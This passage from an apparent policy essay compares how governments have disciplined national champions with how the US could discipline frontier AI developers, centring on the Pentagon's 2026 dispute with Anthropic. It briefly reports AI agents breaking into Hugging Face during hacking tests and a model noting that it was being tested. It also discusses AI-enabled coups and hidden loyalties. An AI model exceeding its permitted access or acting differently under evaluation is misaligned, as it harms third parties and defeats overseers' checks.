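If Beijing expects to make its own advanced chips within ten years, it has a reason to wait, because an attack would then harm it less. If it expects foreign controls to tighten and Taiwan to be better armed, waiting is less attractive. Defense Priorities warns that American efforts to strengthen deterrence could persuade Beijing that it is losing its chance to attack.

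## What carries over to a frontier AI firm

Demand for AI pays for much of TSMC's expansion, and a large part of that demand comes from the American companies that develop frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. So far, the US government has been able to do without one of these companies more easily than Seoul could do without Samsung. The best evidence is its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, in which each side had to show how well it could manage without the other.

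### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

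On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he had many other vendors. He gave the company three days to agree or face one of two penalties. He could label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national security requires. Barring Anthropic would make sense only if the Pentagon could do without Claude, and in that case it would have no need to compel the company to supply it.

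Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Yet on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

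The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government in public. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

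One win was enough for the government to leave contractors exposed if they use Claude for the Pentagon, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They can probably still use it for other work, which the Justice Department conceded in the California case was not covered by the designation, according to a law firm's note, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

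By early December neither side had given way. Anthropic had kept its two restrictions and lost most of its Pentagon work, and the Pentagon had found other suppliers, though not immediately. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a post on a partisan blog, cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. It also quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". According to press reports cited in the California order, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. Mythos is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and the government made an exception because it saw no equal substitute.

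The six-month phase-out is a rough official estimate of how long it takes to replace an AI developer, whereas a new maker of large airliners would need about a decade.

Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. Judge Lin suspended them in late March, so nobody knows how large the loss would have been. On 19 November the company listed its shares on Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a first share sale, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Beijing, by contrast, had stopped Ant's listing ten days after Jack Ma's speech. American regulators check whether a company has told investors the truth, and a president cannot easily use that check against a company he is quarrelling with.

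### How much the leading developer can demand

Suppose the leading laboratory's model is worth 100 to the state and the next-best is worth 90. Switching costs 5, so the state would be left with 85 if it switched. The leader can therefore extract at most 15, either as a higher price or as limits on what the state may do with the model. If the two sides split the gain from a deal evenly, as in the earlier bargaining example, the leader gets 7.5. A restriction that lowered the model's value to the state by 20 would make the state switch.

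| Situation | Leader's model | Best alternative | Cost of switching | Most the leader can extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 90 | 5 | 15 |
| The leader pulls ahead | 150 | 90 | 5 | 65 |
| Agencies build their systems around the leader's model | 100 | 90 | 30 | 40 |
| All laboratories refuse the same use, and the state has only an older model of its own | 100 | 40 | 5 | 65 |

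A leading AI firm could pull ahead if its models speed up its research more than its rivals' models speed up theirs. Akimitsu cites work by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who argue that economies of scale in computing power, data and talent push this market towards concentration. The evidence so far suggests otherwise. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic only in 2021, and a few years later the Pentagon was using its models for classified work.

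Switching suppliers may become harder sooner. An office that uses a chatbot to draft letters can change supplier in a day, but an agency that has tested and approved a model for hundreds of tasks and connected it to its databases has to repeat much of that work. The leader could therefore gain leverage without improving its model.

In the last row, the laboratories are indispensable as a group, but no single one is. Hegseth's position was strong partly because, as he told Anthropic, his other vendors had never raised its concerns. Some of those vendors' employees did share the concerns. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity. If enough of those employees refused to work on autonomous weapons, their companies might have to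 impose the same limit, and the Pentagon would have fewer alternatives even if the companies had agreed nothing among themselves. A formal agreement could break competition law. The Korean and Chinese governments also found that they could punish one large company but not all of them together.

### Judging performance

Exports worked as a yardstick in Korea because foreign buyers could refuse the goods. AI developers mostly advertise scores on standard tests, which they can influence. In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, was tuned for conversation and differed from the version it released. Sales to foreign customers are a better guide, but a developer with patient investors can sell below cost, as a Korean exporter could when cheap loans made up for its losses.

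A government can also run its own tests. According to the California order, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies evaluate each new Claude model before the military uses it, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the evaluation. This works well for accuracy but less well for rare or hidden behaviour, because a model, unlike the Korean shirts that American department stores bought, may act differently when tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during tests that it was probably being tested.

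### Money and the Intel stake

Park Chung-hee could discipline the chaebol because they needed state loans. Washington has little to withhold from frontier AI firms, because they can fund themselves from private sources. Anthropic raised about 400 times the full value of its Pentagon agreement in November. Google pays for its models largely out of its advertising profits, and Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have invested heavily in the other developers.

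Washington has more leverage over Intel, which needed money. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Two weeks later Intel agreed to give the government a 9.9 percent stake in exchange for federal funding it had been awarded but had not yet received. Tan kept his job. The government took no seat on the board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters.

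The government also obtained the right to buy roughly 240 million more shares, about 5 percent of the company, at $20 each if Intel gives up majority control of its factories. This right would be worth about $4.8 billion at a share price of $40, at the other shareholders' expense, and nothing at $20 or less. It therefore penalizes a sale of the factories least when Intel is in trouble and its share price is low, which is when a sale is most likely.

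The Intel stake may still help the government in its dealings with AI developers. They all depend on the same few suppliers, and a second American maker of advanced chips would make a crisis in Taiwan less dangerous for them.

### Moving abroad, and pressure from abroad

A company could copy a trained model to another country within hours, because the model is a set of files. But serving millions of customers and training the next model take data centres full of advanced chips, and the US government decides which of those chips may leave the country. OpenAI's planned data centre in Abu Dhabi, for example, depends on American licences. A frontier laboratory could move less easily than ASML, which could expand abroad without the Dutch government's permission. Its researchers can leave much more easily than the company can move, as Anthropic's founders showed when they left OpenAI.

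TSMC makes nearly all the processors that American laboratories use, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The Netherlands can also affect the supply through lithography machines, South Korea through memory, and China through refined minerals. Replacing one laboratory with another would not reduce this exposure, and Akimitsu notes that American antitrust law cannot reach suppliers under foreign or state control. Taiwan is unlikely to use its position against the United States, because it needs American weapons. But a blockade of Taiwan or an earthquake there would hurt all the laboratories at once.

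The European Commission can reach American developers through their European customers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales, or €15 million if that is more, so a developer with sales of €50 billion would risk at most €1.5 billion. Withdrawing the model would hurt the developer more, but it would also hurt every European business that relied on it, so threats of fines or ordered changes are more credible. Washington may retaliate even against these, since it already lists EU fines on Google among its trade complaints.

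Europe's candidate for a champion is Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron urged television viewers to download its chatbot instead of ChatGPT. That September ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder, with about 11 percent. The stake gives Mistral money and a prominent European industrial customer, but it does not free the company from American control, because ASML does not make processors and Mistral still has to buy them, mostly from Nvidia.

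Mistral is favoured but not indispensable, because European users can choose from several stronger American models. Its main value to France is as a fallback. Suppose the best American model is worth 100 to France and Mistral's is worth 60. If France lost access to American models, it would lose 40 plus the cost of switching, instead of the 100 it would lose without Mistral. Washington could still weaken the fallback by restricting Nvidia's sales, though chips already in European data centres would keep working.

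### Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia's market position helps explain why Trump treated it very differently from Anthropic. *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 90 percent. Trump said in July 2025 that he had considered breaking up the company, until aides explained how hard it would be for rivals to catch up.

In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies that she was a spy. On 17 November the chairman announced that the directors did not intend to bring Huang back, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. Vice-President J.D. Vance then pressed the president's case for reinstating him with the board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump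 tapped Vance as emissary to Nvidia board to ease concerns*. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that officials spent a weekend planning and gave the company assurances. On 22 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. Trump said, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

Trump argued that both Nvidia and the American economy needed Huang, much as Korean governments had justified clemency for Samsung's leaders. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30 percent on the day of the announcement, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). Samsung's shares had risen while Lee Jae-yong was in prison, so the case that Nvidia needed Huang looks stronger than the case that Samsung needed Lee. But investors may have valued Huang's access to Trump as much as his management. Huang had persuaded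 the government to let chipmakers sell some AI chips to China, and a successor might not have been able to. Eleven days are also too short to show whether Nvidia could design good chips without him.

The president intervened to restore an executive and does not seem to have demanded anything from the company in return. His support could weaken the state's position later. The Justice Department is investigating whether a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips smuggled them, and members of Congress questioned Huang about smuggling in early December. The next day Trump told reporters he had seen nothing that should make Huang leave, according to AP. If investigators find that Nvidia broke export rules, officials will have to punish a company whose leader the president has publicly cleared. Nvidia has promised some supervision of its own, including a new committee of independent directors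 to oversee its export-control compliance.

### An inquiry and a voluntary accord

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

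An inquiry is a credible tool because nobody loses access to a model. But the commission has to show that laws against unfair or deceptive business practices cover accidents like this one, which could take years. The aviation regulator could limit Boeing's production until the company satisfied its inspectors, but the trade commission does not license AI models, so a developer can keep releasing them during the legal dispute.

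On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's case against it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord does not discipline the companies because it has no penalties, and even a penalty did not stop General Electric from breaking a promise to France. The auditors could still be useful if they tell the government what it cannot find out for itself, but if the companies choose and pay them, they will face the same pressures as the Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the regulator.

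### Too important to fail, or easy to replace?

Trump called Huang a "National Treasure" (Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*), and Macron has promoted Mistral in similar terms. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in November 2025 that a government "backstop" could help finance the company's chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want government guarantees.

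David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout. The United States had at least five major developers, he wrote, and "If one fails, others will take its place." Hegseth's remark about other vendors rested on the same view, as did the appeals court's refusal in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation. The judges weighed the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

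Sacks is probably right about the failure of one developer. A collapse in demand for AI would hit all of them together, along with the owners of their data centres and those owners' lenders. In 1972 Park's government postponed repayment of companies' informal debts and cut the interest on them because many borrowers were in trouble at the same time. Lenders may reasonably doubt that Washington would act differently, despite what Sacks wrote.

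Others reject the comparison with older champions because they think it understates what AI developers could become. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists AI companies among those who might use the technology to seize power, noting that they control data centres and the best models and reach many millions of users. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone seizing power has needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could replace them. A developer's leaders might even build systems with a hidden loyalty to themselves, which no chipmaker could have done.

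The Pentagon made a milder version of this argument in court. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The California order found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, though ASML can reportedly disable its most advanced machines remotely. But the Washington judges thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could shape a later version before delivery. Their concern is hard to dismiss, but it applies to every developer. The Pentagon conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose inner workings its users cannot inspect. Buying from OpenAI instead gives the government a more agreeable supplier but no better way to check the model.

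A think tank aligned with Trump has also cited Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of frontier AI to support the Pentagon against the company (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The more dangerous a developer says its technology is, the harder it becomes to argue that a private company should decide how the state uses it. That does not settle who should decide, since Anthropic's two restrictions were meant to limit what the state itself could do with its AI.

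### Which tools would still work

The table takes the tools that states used on the earlier champions and tests them on the leading American AI developers, with exceptions noted.

| Tool | Condition that made it work | Does the condition hold now? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy loans (Korea) | Companies could not borrow as cheaply elsewhere | No. Investors and parent companies supply far more than the state |
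| Export targets (Korea) | Foreign customers could refuse the goods | Partly. They can refuse, but developers can sell below cost |
| Competing firms (Korea, China) | A rival could take over the work | Yes for one developer, but not if all of them refuse the same thing |
| Letting the firm fail (Daewoo) | New owners could keep the factories running | Probably for data centres, less surely for research teams that can resign |
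| Prosecuting the leader (Samsung) | The company kept running without him | Untested |
| Launch aid (Airbus) | Private lenders would not take the risk | No. It might hold for Mistral |
| Limits on output (Boeing) | The company needed a regulator's approval to expand | No. The EU can restrict a model, but only in its own market |
| Exclusion from government contracts (Boeing's rockets) | Another supplier was ready | Mostly. The Pentagon allowed six months to replace Claude |
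| Conditions on mergers and foreign buyers (Alstom) | The buyer needed official approval | Yes, though only when someone wants to buy |
| Halting a share sale (Ant) | The state could withhold permission, and courts would not intervene | No. Anthropic listed during its dispute |
| State shareholding (ByteDance, Intel) | The company needed the state's permission or money | Hardly. Chinese developers depend more on their government |
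| Export licences (ASML) | The product was a machine that had to cross a border | Partly. The state can license chips, but foreigners can use a model over the internet |
| Roads, housing and electricity (ASML, TSMC) | The company wanted to expand where the state could help | Yes. Data centres need land and a great deal of power |
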